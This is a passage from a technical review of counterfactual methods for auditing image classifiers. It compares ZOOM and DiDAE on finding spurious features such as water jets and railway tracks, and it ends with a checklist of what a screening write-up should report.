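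When the team repeated the test with a generator trained on labelled attributes, the fringe again ranked first, but the other attributes scored lower than with StyleGAN2. They say the scores were lower because this generator separates attributes better. If they are right, some of ZOOM's smaller scores come from edits that change more than the named attribute.

In a user study, people agreed 91 to 94% of the time that ZOOM's edited faces still had their original label. For perceived age, retraining the classifier on edited pictures raised the share that failed to flip it after 25 search steps from 20% to 97%, and barely changed its accuracy on photographs. As with the retraining result for Detect, the edited test pictures came from the same method as the training pictures.

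ZOOM's main weakness is that it can't find an influence that nobody thought to write down. It also depends heavily on CLIP, which supplies the directions and helps enforce the penalty on changing the label. If CLIP associates heavy eyebrows with glasses, the eyebrow direction may also add faint frames, and the penalty may not prevent this. Channel screening has neither problem, so it makes sense to use it to find candidates and then use ZOOM to measure those with clear names.

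### Counting only confirmed flips

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, build confirmation into the ranking. Their system, DiDAE, replaces StyleGAN2 with a frozen image encoder and a diffusion model that turns the encoder's output back into a picture. It moves along directions instead of channels, and takes these directions from a dictionary that another network learned in advance. The dictionary for photographs of everyday objects has 6,144 directions, which DiDAE ranks as follows.

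1. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the dictionary, using a penalty that leaves only a few directions with any weight. The others drop out.
2. For each picture and remaining direction, move to the highest or lowest value seen in real pictures, whichever should push the classifier towards the other answer.
3. If the linear model predicts a flip, generate the edited picture.
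4. Run the real classifier on it and check that the answer changed.
5. Encode the edited picture again and check that it moved in the intended direction. Only then does the flip count.

The linear model plays the role of the gradient, and the last two steps check its predictions. In one test, Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fireboats from lifeboats, on pictures chosen so that it would rely on the jet of water. The linear model predicted 444 flips for the water-jet direction. The real classifier changed its answer on 109 of them, and 92 passed the final check. For another direction, which an automatic naming tool had labelled "hertfordshire", the linear model predicted 309 flips but only 4 passed the final check, so a ranking by predictions alone would have put a nearly useless direction second.

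DiDAE also found a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs to distinguish freight cars from passenger cars relied on a view down the railway tracks, and sometimes classified an empty track as a freight car.

Bender and colleagues test their repairs on real photographs with known contents, which gives stronger evidence than accuracy on generated pictures. After retraining, the fireboat classifier's average accuracy across groups with and without the jet rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the gain was on pictures without a jet, as expected if the classifier had stopped relying on it. The freight-car improvement, from 96.4% to 97.2%, is less convincing. Before the repair, the classifier got only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong in pictures with tracks, so one or two pictures could account for the change.

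Two of DiDAE's choices would improve a channel screen. It sets the length of each move by the values that occur in real pictures, while Detect uses the same step for every channel. It also checks that the edited picture contains the intended change. But counting only flips is too strict for an audit, since a channel that lowers the logit from 8 to 2 would score zero. The linear model may also drop a direction that matters, especially if it already includes a similar one, and Bender and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Testing a random sample of the dropped directions would provide an estimate here too.

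The final check confirms only that the intended number moved, and many of the edits that added tracks also rearranged the whole scene. A person still had to judge what each direction meant and whether it was spurious. Bender did this for these photographs.

### What to report

Readers can judge a screen of this kind if the write-up states:

- the generator, the classifier, the truncation setting, the numerical precision and whether the generator's noise was fixed
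- the score, including any scaling, and the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad
- how many channels were kept in each layer, and why
- the size and direction of the edits, the threshold, and whether it was set in advance
- how many faces were used for screening and how many new ones for confirmation
- how many of the selected channels passed, compared with random channels from the same layers
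- how many rejected channels were tested, how many passed, and the resulting upper limit on the misses
- who or what judged relevance, the exact question, the rate of agreement with people, and how many channels had mixed verdicts
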